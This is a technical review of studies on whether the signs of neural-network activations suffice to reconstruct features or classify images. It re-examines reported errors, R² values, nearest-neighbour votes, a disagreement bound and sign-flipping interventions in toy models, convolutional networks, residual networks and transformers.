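In *Bag of Dims*, an earlier version of *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla trained the toy model at five settings. A feature counts as represented if the model has stored it, which Elhage and colleagues judge by the length of the feature's column. For each represented feature, Nalagatla tested whether the number of matching signs in the hidden state could detect it with an AUC above 0.7.

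| Features (n) | Dimensions (d) | Probability active (s) | Represented | Detected from signs | Error, full state | Error, signs only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 0.05 | 10 | 8 (80%) | 0.0112 | 0.0148 | 1.3 |
| 40 | 5 | 0.02 | 6 | 6 (100%) | 0.0039 | 0.0061 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.01 | 7 | 5 (71%) | 0.0016 | 0.0028 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.05 | 24 | 23 (96%) | 0.00086 | 0.0098 | 11.4 |
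| 200 | 20 | 0.02 | 22 | 22 (100%) | 0.00013 | 0.0062 | 47.4 |

The signs are enough to detect 71–100% of the represented features, but an AUC of 0.7 is a lenient threshold. In the five-feature example, suppose exactly one feature is active at a time and all five are equally common. A detector for feature 1 responds to the code (+1, +1). It scores feature 1 above features 3, 4 and 5 and ties it with feature 2, so its AUC is (3 + ½)/4 = 0.875. Features 1 and 2 would both count as detected, even though they can't be distinguished by their signs.

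In the later version, Nalagatla and colleagues add a comparison with the model's decoder. They project the hidden state onto each feature's column and apply the same detection criterion. In the setting with 100 features and five dimensions, signs and projection each detect 15 of the 17 represented features. In the other four settings, both detect every represented feature. The researchers conclude that reading only the signs loses nothing compared with using the decoder.

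Two methods with the same number of passes can differ in accuracy. In the five-feature example with random strengths, projection reaches an AUC of 0.92 for feature 1 and signs reach 0.875, so both would pass. The results still show that the signs carry usable information about each feature when a detector tests for one feature at a time.

Nalagatla and colleagues go further and write that the sign pattern "suffices to identify which features are active". That can't be strictly true with five dimensions, because five signs allow only 32 patterns. The smallest model in the later version represents 16 features, which can form 120 pairs, so most pairs must share a sign pattern with another pair or a single feature.

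### What the sign-only errors measure

To calculate the error columns, Nalagatla took the signs of each hidden state, multiplied them by that state's average magnitude and passed the result through the toy model's decoder. These errors therefore compare features before and after decoding, unlike the relative error of the hidden state.

A scale computed separately for each input preserves one number about magnitude, and if only one feature is active, that number tracks the feature's strength. At five dimensions, given the number of features that the later version's models represent, exactly one is active in 66–92% of the inputs that contain any. The test therefore keeps one magnitude per input, often the most important one, although Nalagatla and colleagues describe the result as what remains "with magnitudes discarded entirely". A stricter test would use the same scale for every input.

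Nalagatla concludes that at five dimensions the signs reach "60–77% of full reconstruction quality". These percentages are the inverses of the error ratios (1/1.3 is 77% and 1/1.7 is about 60%). They don't measure what share of the full model's reconstruction the signs recover, and they can be high even when the reconstruction is nearly worthless. If a full model removed 10% of the error of always outputting zero, and a sign-only version removed none of it, the percentage would still be 90%.

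The paper doesn't give the error of always outputting zero. If all features are equally important, this error is s/3 per feature, because each feature is active with probability s and the average square of a number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 is 1/3.

| Setting | Error of always outputting zero | Share removed by the full state | Share removed by signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 20, d = 5 | 0.0167 | 33% | 11% |
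| n = 40, d = 5 | 0.0067 | 42% | 9% |
| n = 100, d = 5 | 0.0033 | 52% | 16% |
| n = 100, d = 20 | 0.0167 | 95% | 41% |
| n = 200, d = 20 | 0.0067 | 98% | 7% |

Compared with a baseline that always outputs zero, the signs do far worse than Nalagatla's percentages suggest. At the three settings with five dimensions, the baseline would reach 67%, 59% and 48% of "full quality", while the signs reach 76%, 64% and 57%.

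### The missing importance weights

The baseline of s/3 depends on the importance weights, which neither version's appendix on the toy model states. The weights may not have been equal, because the table of represented features shows that with 40 features, the model represented only six. If all 40 counted equally in the error, representing six could remove little more than 15% of it, but the calculation above gives a reduction of 42%. Either the error covered only the represented features, or the weights favoured them.

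Decaying weights could change the conclusion in either direction. With 20 features, Elhage and colleagues' weights, which fall by 30% from one feature to the next, add up to 3.3 and average 0.17. If Nalagatla averaged the weighted errors over the features, always outputting zero would give an error of only 0.0028. The signs would give five times that error and the full state four times, which is hard to believe of a model trained to minimise it. If Nalagatla added up the weighted errors, as in the original loss, always outputting zero would give an error of 0.056. The full state would remove 80% of that error and the signs 73%.

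The two errors published in *Bag of Dims* are therefore consistent with the signs preserving almost all of what the full state achieves or only about a third of it. Determining which is right also requires the weights.

### Are the large ratios harmless?

At 20 dimensions, the sign-only error is 11.4 times the full error in one case and 47.4 times in another. Nalagatla says the ratios are this large because the full errors are close to zero, and that the sign-only reconstruction "remains accurate in absolute terms".

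A tiny denominator inflates the ratio, but the absolute errors are small at every setting because the features are zero on 95–99% of inputs, so a constant output of zero is usually right. A fair comparison therefore needs settings with the same s. For features active on 2% of inputs, the sign-only error is 0.0061 with five dimensions and 0.0062 with 20, while the full error falls from 0.0039 to 0.00013. If the two settings weight their features alike, the wider model reconstructs its features about 30 times more accurately from full activations, but no more accurately from signs alone.

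With equal weights, an error of 0.0062 is 93% of the error from outputting zeros. The error is low mainly because the features are rarely active, so it isn't evidence of accurate reconstruction.

### The revised results

Nalagatla and colleagues dropped the error ratio in the later version because its denominator approaches zero as the model improves. They instead report R², the share of importance-weighted variance that a reconstruction explains. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1.

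| Setting | Represented | R², full state | R², signs only | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 20, d = 5 | 16 | 0.856 | 0.597 | 70% |
| n = 40, d = 5 | 16 | 0.905 | 0.625 | 69% |
| n = 100, d = 5 | 17 | 0.902 | 0.570 | 63% |
| n = 100, d = 20 | 41 | 0.975 | 0.546 | 56% |
| n = 200, d = 20 | 46 | 0.983 | 0.431 | 44% |

These numbers are better to rely on because R² already includes the right baseline, but they come from different models. The earlier models represented 10, 6, 7, 24 and 22 features at the same five settings, and the appendix does not explain the increase. Each setting was also run with only one random seed, so it is impossible to tell how much a favourable rotation contributed to the results.

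We can infer something about the missing weights from the errors and R² values. Dividing an error by 1 − R² gives the variance to be explained, which is about 0.025 for 20 features in five dimensions and 0.011 for 100 features in 20 dimensions. Features are equally rare in both settings, so weights of 1 would give 0.016 in both. The weights must therefore have differed from 1, and by different amounts in the two settings, so s/3 is the wrong baseline for these models.

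The revised results for signs fall between the extremes that the earlier errors allowed. Nalagatla and colleagues write that signs "still carry most of" the variance that the full state explains. This holds at four settings but not at 200 features in 20 dimensions, where the signs retain 44% of that variance. The loss at 20 dimensions was therefore not just an effect of small denominators.

The authors think that signs identify the active features and magnitudes add their strengths. One test is to compare the sign-only reconstructions with a decoder that knows exactly which features are active and guesses a strength of ½ for each. That decoder would have an R² of 0.74 to 0.75 at these settings, whatever the importance weights, because all the features at one setting have the same distribution. The sign-only reconstructions score 0.43 to 0.63, even with the extra scale. The toy model's decoder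 therefore recovers less from the signs than it would from a list of the active features, so some of the information lost with the magnitudes must be about which features are active.

A decoder trained on sign codes might do better. The toy model learned its columns and biases for hidden states with their magnitudes intact. Its biases cancel interference of a certain size, and reconstructing from signs alone changes that size.

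It isn't clear from these experiments why the signs retain less at 20 dimensions, because two other things change with the width. First, the single scale covers 20 coordinates instead of five, so it restores a smaller part of the magnitudes. Second, the hidden state is more often a mixture of features. On average, 2.1 represented features are active at once in the model with 100 features and 0.9 in the one with 200, compared with 0.2 to 0.8 at five dimensions. When several features are active, one scale cannot give the strength of each. Separating these causes would require varying the width while holding the number of active features fixed.

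### Mutual information between signs

Both versions also use the toy model to argue that real language models are not in the regime where superposition matters. Their evidence is the mutual information between the signs of two coordinates, which is the number of bits one sign gives about the other. It is 0 if the signs are independent and 1 if they always agree and each is positive half the time.

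| Setting | Mean bits, earlier version | Mean bits, later version |
|---|---|---|
| n = 20, d = 5 | 0.062 | 0.071 |
| n = 40, d = 5 | 0.095 | 0.052 |
| n = 100, d = 5 | 0.045 | 0.043 |
| n = 100, d = 20 | 0.015 | 0.006 |
| n = 200, d = 20 | 0.005 | 0.006 |

In the later version, the mean for pairs of coordinates in four language models is at most 0.0036 bits, which is much closer to the toy model's values at 20 dimensions than at five. The columns also overlap less at 20 dimensions, where the average absolute cosine between two represented features is 0.05 to 0.07, compared with about 0.33 at five. Part of that drop comes from the extra dimensions alone, since the average for random directions would fall from 0.38 to 0.18. Nalagatla and colleagues conclude that this coupling reflects the pressure of a narrow bottleneck, which real transformers do not seem to be under.

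Inputs on which every feature is zero could instead explain much of the change. On such an input the hidden state is exactly zero, and the mutual information formula codes each zero coordinate as "not positive", so all the signs agree. These inputs make up 36–45% of the data in the settings with five dimensions and less than 2% in those with 20. Even if the signs were otherwise independent and balanced, these inputs alone would produce between 0.049 and 0.065 bits of mutual information at five dimensions and almost none at 20. Neither appendix mentions excluding them.

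Signs can also have low mutual information in a model that uses superposition. The toy models with 20 dimensions store 41 and 46 features, more than two per dimension, yet their signs are nearly independent. Two opposed pairs of features rotated by 45° are a clearer example. If the four features are equally common and only one is active at a time, the four sign codes are also equally common. The mutual information between the two signs is then exactly zero, even though the model stores four features in two dimensions.

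## Reading an image classifier's decision from its signs

An image classifier only has to pick one class per image, so the signs of its activations could be enough to get the right answer even if they reconstruct the hidden state as imperfectly as they did in the toy models.

### Early studies of on-off patterns

Early tests used ReLU networks, in which the sign code shows which units are active. In 2014, Agrawal and colleagues studied a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network had five convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image, followed by two fully connected layers. They ran it on PASCAL VOC 2007, a smaller data set with 20 kinds of object. For each layer, they trained one set of linear classifiers on the original activations and another on the same activations with every positive value set to 1.

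The scores below are mean average precision. A classifier scores 100 if, for each of the 20 objects, it ranks every image that contains the object above every image that doesn't.

| Layer | Share of activations above zero | Score, full activations | Score, on-off pattern | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 87.5% | 25.1 | 17.7 | 7.4 |
| Convolutional 2 | 44.5% | 45.3 | 43.0 | 2.3 |
| Convolutional 3 | 31.8% | 50.7 | 47.2 | 3.5 |
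| Convolutional 4 | 32.0% | 54.5 | 51.5 | 3.0 |
| Convolutional 5 | 27.7% | 65.6 | 60.8 | 4.8 |
| Fully connected 6 | 16.1% | 71.7 | 71.5 | 0.2 |
| Fully connected 7 | 21.6% | 74.1 | 73.7 | 0.4 |

In the last two layers, the loss is no larger than the reported error of the scores. The first layer loses the most, perhaps partly because its signs rarely vary. Its outputs are maxima over neighbouring ReLU units, so most are positive, and a sign holds at most 0.54 bits on average. But that can't be the whole reason, since layer 6 loses almost nothing and its limit is only slightly higher, at 0.64 bits. Agrawal and colleagues also tried object detection, where the classifier must find each object's position. With layer 5, the score fell from 47.6 to 45.7.

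In 2021, He and colleagues compared the on-off pattern of a whole network to a hash code. Almost every training image had a unique code, and images of the same class tended to have similar codes. In five convolutional networks, assigning each image the majority class among the nearest codes correctly classified 98.6% to 99.5% of the handwritten digits in MNIST. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the codes of plain feedforward networks reached only about 50% accuracy, but the networks themselves did no better. *Dual Graphs of Polyhedral Decompositions for the Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2022) used such codes to detect images altered to fool a classifier. It also suggested sorting activations into more than two bins, which would keep some information about magnitude.

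These studies trained new classifiers on the codes. *On-Off Pattern Encoding and Path-Count Encoding as Deep Neural Network Representations* (Jung, Choi and colleagues, 2024, reporting research done in 2020) instead kept the original network. It replaced one layer's activations with their on-off pattern, multiplied by a constant to restore the layer's scale, and ran the remaining layers without retraining. On CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed close to the original when the last convolutional layer was replaced, but fell when a middle layer was. Accuracy fell most at the layers with the most active units. VGG16, a deeper network trained on ImageNet, also did well with the last convolutional layer's pattern, though accuracy fluctuated from layer to layer.

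Jung and colleagues also tried to predict magnitudes from the signs in earlier layers. For each unit, they counted the paths from the input that pass only through active units, and used that count in place of the activation. The count improved on the plain on-off pattern for MNIST but not for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, where it was almost unrelated to the size of the weighted sums that enter the ReLUs.

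### How an on-off pattern selects a linear map

An active ReLU unit outputs its weighted sum unchanged, and an inactive one outputs zero. Once we know which units are active, we can delete the rest. The remaining network is a chain of weighted sums, which is equivalent to a single weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. For one hidden layer with weights W and biases b, and a readout with weights V and biases c,

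scores = V·D·(Wx + b) + c

where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. D is the only part that changes with the on-off pattern. A deeper network has one such matrix per layer.

Suppose a network has two inputs and two hidden units, z₁ = x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 2. The score for answer A is twice the first activation, and the score for B is the second activation.

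| Active units | A's score minus B's score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 2x₁ − 2x₂ | Always A |
| Second only | 2 − x₁ − x₂ | Always B |
| Both | x₁ − 3x₂ + 2 | Depends on the input |
| Neither | 0 | Tie |

The inputs (2, 1) and (3, 2) both activate both units, but the difference in scores is 1 for the first and −1 for the second, so the classifier gives them different answers. The on-off pattern therefore determines the formula, but it determines the answer only in regions that no boundary between classes crosses. Whether real images mostly fall in such regions is an empirical question.

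With SiLU, GELU or tanh, the signs divide up the inputs in the same way, but the scores are not linear within each region.

### Nearest neighbours in the last layer

In *The Sign Code* (October 2026), Göring and colleagues extended the nearest-neighbour test to smooth activation functions. For each trained network, they recorded the signs of the last hidden layer's activations on the training images. They then classified each test image by a majority vote among the 15 training images whose signs were nearest in Hamming distance. The vote used no magnitudes, no weights and no signs from earlier layers.

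They trained 540 networks, covering every combination of

- three architectures: feedforward networks, ResNet-18 (a convolutional network whose blocks add their output to their input) and vision transformers (which treat patches of an image as tokens);
- four activation functions: ReLU, SiLU, GELU and tanh;
- three data sets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes;
- five training-set sizes, from 1,000 to 50,000 images;
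- three random seeds.

The vote's accuracy was close to the full network's throughout, and Göring and colleagues saw no systematic difference between architectures, activation functions or data sets.

All 540 networks were fairly large. To test the effect of size, Göring and colleagues trained another 353 networks on CIFAR-10 with SiLU. These had 1 to 12 layers or blocks, and the feedforward networks were 4 to 4,096 units wide. They measured the "sign gap", the absolute difference between the vote's error rate and the network's. The gap was large in shallow or narrow networks and fell below 0.03 (three percentage points) when both depth and width were large enough.

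They describe this decline as monotonic, but there is an exception in their check on the number of neighbours, which uses three feedforward networks trained on SVHN, a data set of photographed house numbers.

| Width and depth | Full network | Vote, 1 neighbour | Vote, 5 neighbours | Vote, 20 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 units, 8 layers | 81.7% | 79.9% | 80.8% | 80.9% |
| 1,024 units, 8 layers | 82.6% | 77.7% | 78.0% | 77.8% |
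| 1,024 units, 10 layers | 83.0% | 82.3% | 82.5% | 82.5% |

The number of neighbours hardly matters, but at eight layers the gap is about five points for the wider network and only about one for the narrower one. With 5,000 test images, sampling error is too small to explain the difference. Göring and colleagues say that the wider network is near the transition between large and small gaps, though the narrower one already has a small gap at the same depth. The CIFAR-10 grid has one seed per network, so it can't show how common such exceptions are.

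The vote and the network can also give different answers when the sign gap is small. Two classifiers that are each 80% accurate could disagree on as many as 40% of the images.

### Is this just neural collapse?

If a network is trained for long enough after it fits its training data, the hidden states of each class can shrink towards the class average, a phenomenon called neural collapse. In a fully collapsed network, almost any code for the hidden states would separate the classes, so it would be unsurprising that their signs do.

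Göring and colleagues looked for collapse in feedforward networks trained on SVHN. They measured the ratio of the scatter of hidden states within classes to the scatter between class averages. This ratio would be below 0.1 under meaningful collapse, but it was above 1 in most networks. In most networks, the readout's weights also pointed in quite different directions from the class averages, with a cosine below 0.4. Assigning each test image to the nearest class average gave at most 60–70% accuracy, while the full networks reached about 80%.

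These results rule out collapse as the explanation for those networks. They don't cover the residual networks or transformers, some of which Göring and colleagues trained until they fitted at least 98% of their training images.

Göring and colleagues also report high "sign purity", the share of training images whose code occurs only in their own class. This is weaker evidence of class structure because an image with a unique code would presumably count as pure. A wide layer gives nearly every image a unique code, whether or not the code reflects its class.

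### What a successful vote leaves open

A successful vote doesn't show that training put the class information into the signs. The signs of a wide enough untrained layer also preserve the angles between inputs, so nearest neighbours on its codes should do about as well as nearest neighbours on the pixels. On MNIST, nearest neighbours on the pixels are about 97% accurate, so a high score is little evidence of learning. A good score on CIFAR-10 is stronger evidence, because the pixels give well under 50% accuracy there.

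Göring and colleagues report no control with an untrained network, but the study by He and colleagues includes one. They found that an untrained feedforward network gave almost every MNIST image its own code, but that these codes were poor for classification. In trained CIFAR-10 networks, the first layer's codes also classified images poorly, and later layers' codes did better.

But their untrained networks had only 40 to 60 hidden units, and so few random signs give only a rough estimate of the angle between two images. With 50 signs, the typical error for two images at right angles is about 13°. An untrained layer as wide as those in *The Sign Code* would preserve angles much better, so the poor result from narrow layers may not hold for wide ones.

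Agrawal and colleagues provide indirect evidence that training probably produced much of the information a linear classifier could use in their network's on-off patterns. A linear classifier on the full activations of the last layer scored 30.9 after 5,000 training steps and 74.3 after all 305,000. With on-off patterns from the trained network, a classifier scored almost as high.

Göring and colleagues also don't include a control vote that uses the full hidden states. They compare the vote on signs with the network's readout, so both the classifier and the information it receives change. If nearest neighbours on full hidden states were more accurate than the readout, a sign gap of zero could hide a real loss from discarding magnitudes. Agrawal and colleagues avoided this problem by training the same type of classifier on both versions of the activations.

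*On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations* (2026) also compares features with and without their magnitudes, in layers much wider than their inputs. Reducing ReLU features to on-off patterns lowered classification accuracy by a median of 0.43 percentage points when the layer was 128 times as wide as its input, and by 0.39 points at 256 times. Smaller widths showed no detectable loss. These losses are far below the three-point threshold that Göring and colleagues use, but they show that making a layer very wide does not necessarily eliminate the loss.

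Even information that the signs gained through training may not affect the network's decision. In the vision transformers, for example, the last block has 65 tokens with 256 coordinates each for a CIFAR-10 image, and the vote uses all 16,640 signs. The network's readout uses only the class token's 256 coordinates, so the vote can succeed from information in the patch tokens, which the readout does not use.

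### Splitting the network's own scores

Göring and colleagues also examined the readout itself. Each class score is a sum over the units of the last hidden layer, and each term is a weight w times a sign S times a magnitude M. Replacing M with the unit's conditional mean magnitude, μ(S), splits the score exactly into two parts:

score = [Σ w·S·μ(S) + b] + Σ w·S·(M − μ(S))

The part in brackets is the sign-only score, which is the same for all images with the same sign code. The rest is the residual, which comes from magnitudes above or below their averages.

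Suppose three ReLU units are active, and their mean magnitudes when active are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5. Let their weights for answer A minus their weights for answer B be 1, −0.5 and 0.4.

| | Magnitudes | A's lead over B | Sign-only lead | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | (1.4, 0.5, 0.6) | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Second image | (0.1, 0.9, 0.5) | −0.15 | 0.80 | −0.95 |

Both images have the same signs, so both have the same sign-only lead. The sign-only answer differs from the network's choice for the second image because the residual is negative and larger in magnitude than that lead. The network and its sign-only version can disagree only if this happens for at least one pair of classes.

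Göring and colleagues used this split to measure agreement directly in 120 feedforward SiLU networks trained on SVHN. They computed the averages from training images and measured agreement on test images. With one hidden layer, the two versions agreed on less than 35% of images at every width. At a width of 128 units, agreement was about 50% with two layers and 85% with four. It was above 90% in networks with at least six layers and a width of at least 64 units.

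This supports the claim that the network's decision depends on last-layer signs better than the vote does, because the readout keeps its original weights. But the network still used full magnitudes in every earlier layer to compute those signs.

### The disagreement bound

Göring and colleagues prove a limit on how often the two versions disagree. For each image, they divide the sign-only lead of the network's chosen class over a competitor, ignoring its sign, by the typical size of the residual. The typical size is the root mean square over all inputs with the same sign code and the same chosen class. Z is the smallest of these ratios over all competitors. With C classes,

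disagreement rate ≤ (C − 1) · E[Z⁻²]

The proof has three steps:

1. If the versions disagree, the residual is at least as large as the sign-only lead for some competitor.
2. Markov's inequality limits how often that can happen. The probability that a squared residual reaches a given value is at most its average divided by that value, which here is at most 1/Z².
3. There are C − 1 competitors, so adding up their probabilities and averaging over images gives the bound.

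The theorem assumes that exact ties between class scores have probability zero and that the average squared residuals are finite. Both assumptions held in every network where Göring and colleagues checked them.

The bound is too loose to guarantee much in practice. With ten classes, it is 0.09 if Z is 10 for every image, but 1 if Z is 3, which guarantees nothing because a disagreement rate can't exceed 1. The bound is also always at least C − 1 times the true disagreement rate. If the versions disagree on an image, the residual must exceed the sign-only lead for every input with the same code and the same chosen class, since the network chooses that class for all of them. Z is then at most 1, so that image's term in the average is at least C − 1. With ten classes and 10% disagreement, the bound is at least 0.9.

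If the residuals have thin tails, as a Gaussian does, Göring and colleagues obtain a better bound that falls exponentially with Z². For ten classes, this bound becomes informative at a Z of about 2.4. But the thin-tail assumption held only for layers of up to about 128 units and became less accurate in wider ones.

Z is also hard to measure, because few images share a code in a wide layer. Göring and colleagues therefore estimated the size of the residual as if the units' deviations were uncorrelated. In moderately wide networks, the average squared residual was 1.5 to 3 times this estimate.

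### Does Z grow with the square root of width?

Suppose each of the d units in the last layer adds, on average, an amount m to the sign-only lead. The lead is then d·m. The residual is a sum of deviations that are sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so they partly cancel. If they are uncorrelated and have a typical size σ, their sum is only about √d·σ. The ratio of the two is

Z ≈ (m/σ) · √d

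Width therefore helps only if m is positive. With one hidden layer, m was close to zero on average, and Z stayed below 0.23 even with 4,096 units. Göring and colleagues conclude that depth makes the units' contributions favour the right class and that width averages out the residuals.

The argument also requires m/σ to stay constant as networks get wider. Göring and colleagues report approximate median values of Z for feedforward networks on CIFAR-10, and these suggest that m/σ changes with width.

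| Width | SiLU, 6 layers | SiLU, 12 layers | Tanh, 6 layers | Tanh, 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 256 | 5 | 9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 1,024 | 7 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4,096 | 9 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Width quadruples from each row to the next, so if Z grew with the square root of width, it would double each time and increase eightfold overall. For SiLU, it increases by a factor of about 2.3 with six layers and 1.7 with twelve, possibly because the deviations cancel less well in wider layers. The average absolute correlation between them was at most 0.10 in layers of up to 256 units, but reached about 0.6 in wider ones. The data therefore support the claim that width helps SiLU networks, but not that Z grows with the square root of width.

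### Tanh and residual networks

For tanh, Z stays near 0.5, so the typical residual is larger than the sign-only lead and the bound is useless. Göring and colleagues attribute this to symmetry. SiLU's positive and negative activations have different mean magnitudes, which adds a constant to each sign-only score. They argue that this constant can widen the right class's lead, but it is almost zero for tanh.

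This can't fully explain the difference, because the constant is the same for every image. If it increases A's lead over B on images of A, it reduces B's lead over A on images of B by the same amount. Göring and colleagues also say that SiLU has larger residuals than tanh in 118 of 120 network sizes, and that the difference in Z is therefore entirely due to the leads. But they list values for eight sizes, and SiLU's residual measure is smaller than tanh's in three of them, all with at least 1,024 units. Smaller residuals may therefore be part of SiLU's advantage in the widest networks.

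Z is also low in residual networks. Each block adds its output to its input, so the last layer's magnitudes depend on everything the earlier blocks added. One average per sign therefore predicts them poorly. Göring and colleagues did not test the bound on vision transformers.

The vote on sign codes works for all these networks, but the bound is informative only for feedforward networks with ReLU, SiLU or GELU. For tanh and residual networks, Göring and colleagues rely on experiments that alter signs or magnitudes while the network runs.

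### Using signs to explain a decision

Signs can also help show which part of an image led to a classification. A class activation map (CAM) shows this as a heat map. Each channel of the last convolutional layer has a grid of activations that covers the image. The CAM is the sum of these grids, each multiplied by a weight that reflects the channel's effect on the class score.

Jung and colleagues replaced the activations in this sum with on-off patterns. In two of their three networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet18, only an average and a linear readout follow the last convolutional layer, so the channel weights are fixed and the map contains no activation magnitudes.

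The two versions were compared by tiling four ImageNet photographs into one image and checking whether the map for each photograph's class was brightest on that photograph's tile.

| Network | Correct tile, full activations | Correct tile, on-off patterns |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 97.0% | 97.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 95.9% | 97.7% |
| ResNet18 | 96.3% | 97.2% |

In a second test, they altered pixels in order of their importance on the map and measured how quickly the network's accuracy fell. Full activations did slightly better than on-off patterns. Magnitudes therefore seem to matter little for finding the right photograph but help somewhat in ranking individual pixels.

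*Binarized activations for post-hoc interpretability and representation analysis in deep neural networks*, a thesis from Colorado State University, develops a similar method called Quant-CAM. It discards magnitudes, arguing that they mix up whether a unit takes part in a decision with how strongly it responds. The thesis compares Quant-CAM with Score-CAM, which finds channel weights by running the network on many masked copies of the image. On ResNet-50, a larger residual network, Quant-CAM did 8% better on the test that deletes important pixels and 2% better on the test that inserts them. It was also more than a hundred times faster, and its codes took up a sixtieth of the space that full activations do.

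Quant-CAM and Score-CAM differ in more than their use of magnitudes, so the 8% advantage can't be credited to signs alone. Jung and colleagues' comparison is better controlled because only the activations changed. In both cases, though, the network made its decision using full activations, including their magnitudes, so neither result shows that it relied on signs.

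## Flipping signs and randomising magnitudes inside a network

The nearest-neighbour vote and the sign-only scores both use signs that the network computed with its magnitudes intact. Testing whether the computation itself depends more on signs or on magnitudes requires changing one of them while the network runs. Göring and colleagues did this in two ways and found that networks tolerate random magnitudes far better than flipped signs, though part of that difference comes from how they set up the comparison.

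### The two interventions

Both interventions pick units at random in every hidden layer, each with probability α. Sign flipping lets the damage spread:

1. Compute a layer's activations and multiply the chosen ones by −1.
2. Pass the altered hidden state to the next layer, which computes new signs and magnitudes from it.
3. Flip signs there too, and continue to the readout.

Magnitude replacement repairs the signs as it goes:

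1. Run the unaltered network once and store the signs in every layer.
2. Run it again, replacing each chosen unit's magnitude with |η|, where η is a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution.
3. Reset every sign in the layer to its stored value before computing the next layer.

Flipping the third sign of the hidden state (0.9, −0.2, 1.6, −0.5) gives (0.9, −0.2, −1.6, −0.5). Randomising all four magnitudes of the original state while keeping its signs might give (0.3, −1.1, 0.7, −0.6).

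Göring and colleagues tested feedforward networks on SVHN, the house-number photographs, and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with five random draws per setting.

| Network | Accuracy with 20% of signs flipped | Result with every magnitude replaced |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, all four activation functions | about 10% (chance) | 93–95% accuracy |
| Feedforward, ReLU | about 10% | loses about 36 points |
| Feedforward, GELU | about 10% | loses about 34 points |
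| Feedforward, SiLU | about 10% | loses about 32 points |
| Feedforward, tanh | about 10% | loses about 2 points (80% to 78%) |

For ResNet-18 and the tanh networks, they report that flipping 10% of the signs was already enough to bring accuracy down to chance.

### What reaches the readout

When α = 1, the last hidden layer consists of stored signs multiplied by fresh noise, so nothing the network computed from the altered earlier layers reaches the readout. In a feedforward network, replacing the magnitudes in every layer therefore has the same effect as replacing them in the last hidden layer alone.

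The result shows how well the network's own readout works with last-layer signs that were computed with all earlier magnitudes intact. It is therefore narrower than "every magnitude in every layer" suggests.

Göring and colleagues attribute ResNet-18's robustness to its skip connections, which add each block's input to its output and so "preserve sign structure". But the intervention restores every sign with or without skip connections. Average pooling may be a better explanation. Unlike the feedforward networks, ResNet-18 averages each channel over a grid of positions before the readout, 4 × 4 for CIFAR-10 images. Averaging 16 random magnitudes cuts their noise to a quarter. The average also depends on how many of the 16 signs are positive, so the readout gets a graded number for each channel even though every magnitude is random.

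### Why tanh loses so little

Göring and colleagues explain the feedforward results by symmetry. Any activation function is the sum of an odd part, which changes sign when its input does, and an even part, [φ(z) + φ(−z)]/2, which stays the same. They call the even part invisible to the sign code. At z = 1 the even part is 0.50 for ReLU, 0.34 for GELU, 0.23 for SiLU and zero for tanh, and the losses follow the same order. The sizes match less well, since the even part falls by about half from ReLU to SiLU while the loss falls only from 36 points to 32.

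The signs carry information about this asymmetry because a unit's mean magnitude depends on its sign. The replacement rule discards that information by giving positive and negative activations the same average size, about 0.80. For a six-layer SiLU network with 1,024 units per layer, trained on CIFAR-10, Göring and colleagues report an average asymmetry that corresponds to positive activations about 3.4 times as large as negative ones. For tanh, the two sizes are almost equal, so the rule distorts them little. ReLU is affected most because its inactive units, coded as −1, contribute random negative numbers instead of zeros.

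The sign-only scores suggest how much of the loss comes from the replacement rule. In SiLU networks on SVHN with at least six layers and 64 units per layer, replacing last-layer magnitudes with conditional means changed the answer on fewer than 10% of images, so accuracy can't have fallen by more than 10 points. If the networks in the intervention were of similar size, at least 22 of the 32 points lost came from the random draws rather than from missing information about the image.

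A better version would multiply the random draws by each unit's conditional mean magnitude, or take the magnitude from another image on which the unit has the same sign. Either change would remove the image's own magnitudes while keeping each unit's activation at a typical magnitude.

### How much damage does each intervention do?

Within one layer, flipping a fifth of the signs and replacing all the magnitudes do similar amounts of damage.

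Let fᵢ be −1 for a flipped unit and +1 for any other. Flipping leaves the vector's length unchanged, so the cosine between the altered and original states is

cosine = Σ fᵢhᵢ² / Σ hᵢ²

The average of fᵢ is (1 − α) − α = 1 − 2α. The expected cosine is therefore 1 − 2α, or 0.6 when α = 0.2, whatever the magnitudes are.

With random magnitudes, unit i becomes sᵢ|ηᵢ|, where sᵢ is its original sign. Its product with the original activation is |hᵢ||ηᵢ|. Suppose the layer has n units with Gaussian activations of standard deviation σ. The average of |hᵢ| is σ√(2/π) and the average of |ηᵢ| is √(2/π), so the products add up to about nσ · 2/π. The lengths of the two vectors are about σ√n and √n. Dividing gives

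cosine ≈ 2/π ≈ 0.64

In a Gaussian layer, randomising every magnitude changes the vector's direction as much as flipping 18% of the signs. For rectified Gaussian units, with inactive ones coded as −1, the cosine between the original and altered vectors is lower, at about 0.45, equivalent to flipping about 27% of the signs.

So the local damage can't explain why one intervention brings ResNet-18 down to chance and the other barely affects it, but the restored signs probably can. In an idealised network with random Gaussian weights and units that output their weighted sums unchanged, wide layers preserve the angle between two vectors, so each round of flipping multiplies the cosine by another 0.6. If magnitude damage could spread in the same way, each round would multiply the cosine by 2/π.

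| Layer | 20% of signs flipped | All magnitudes random, damage spreads | All magnitudes random, signs restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.64 |

In this network, flipping signs and randomising magnitudes do almost equal damage when the errors spread through later layers, and restoring the signs accounts for nearly all of the gap between the interventions. Trained networks could behave differently, because training can make later layers correct some errors and amplify others. But the calculation shows that a large gap could appear even if signs had no special role.

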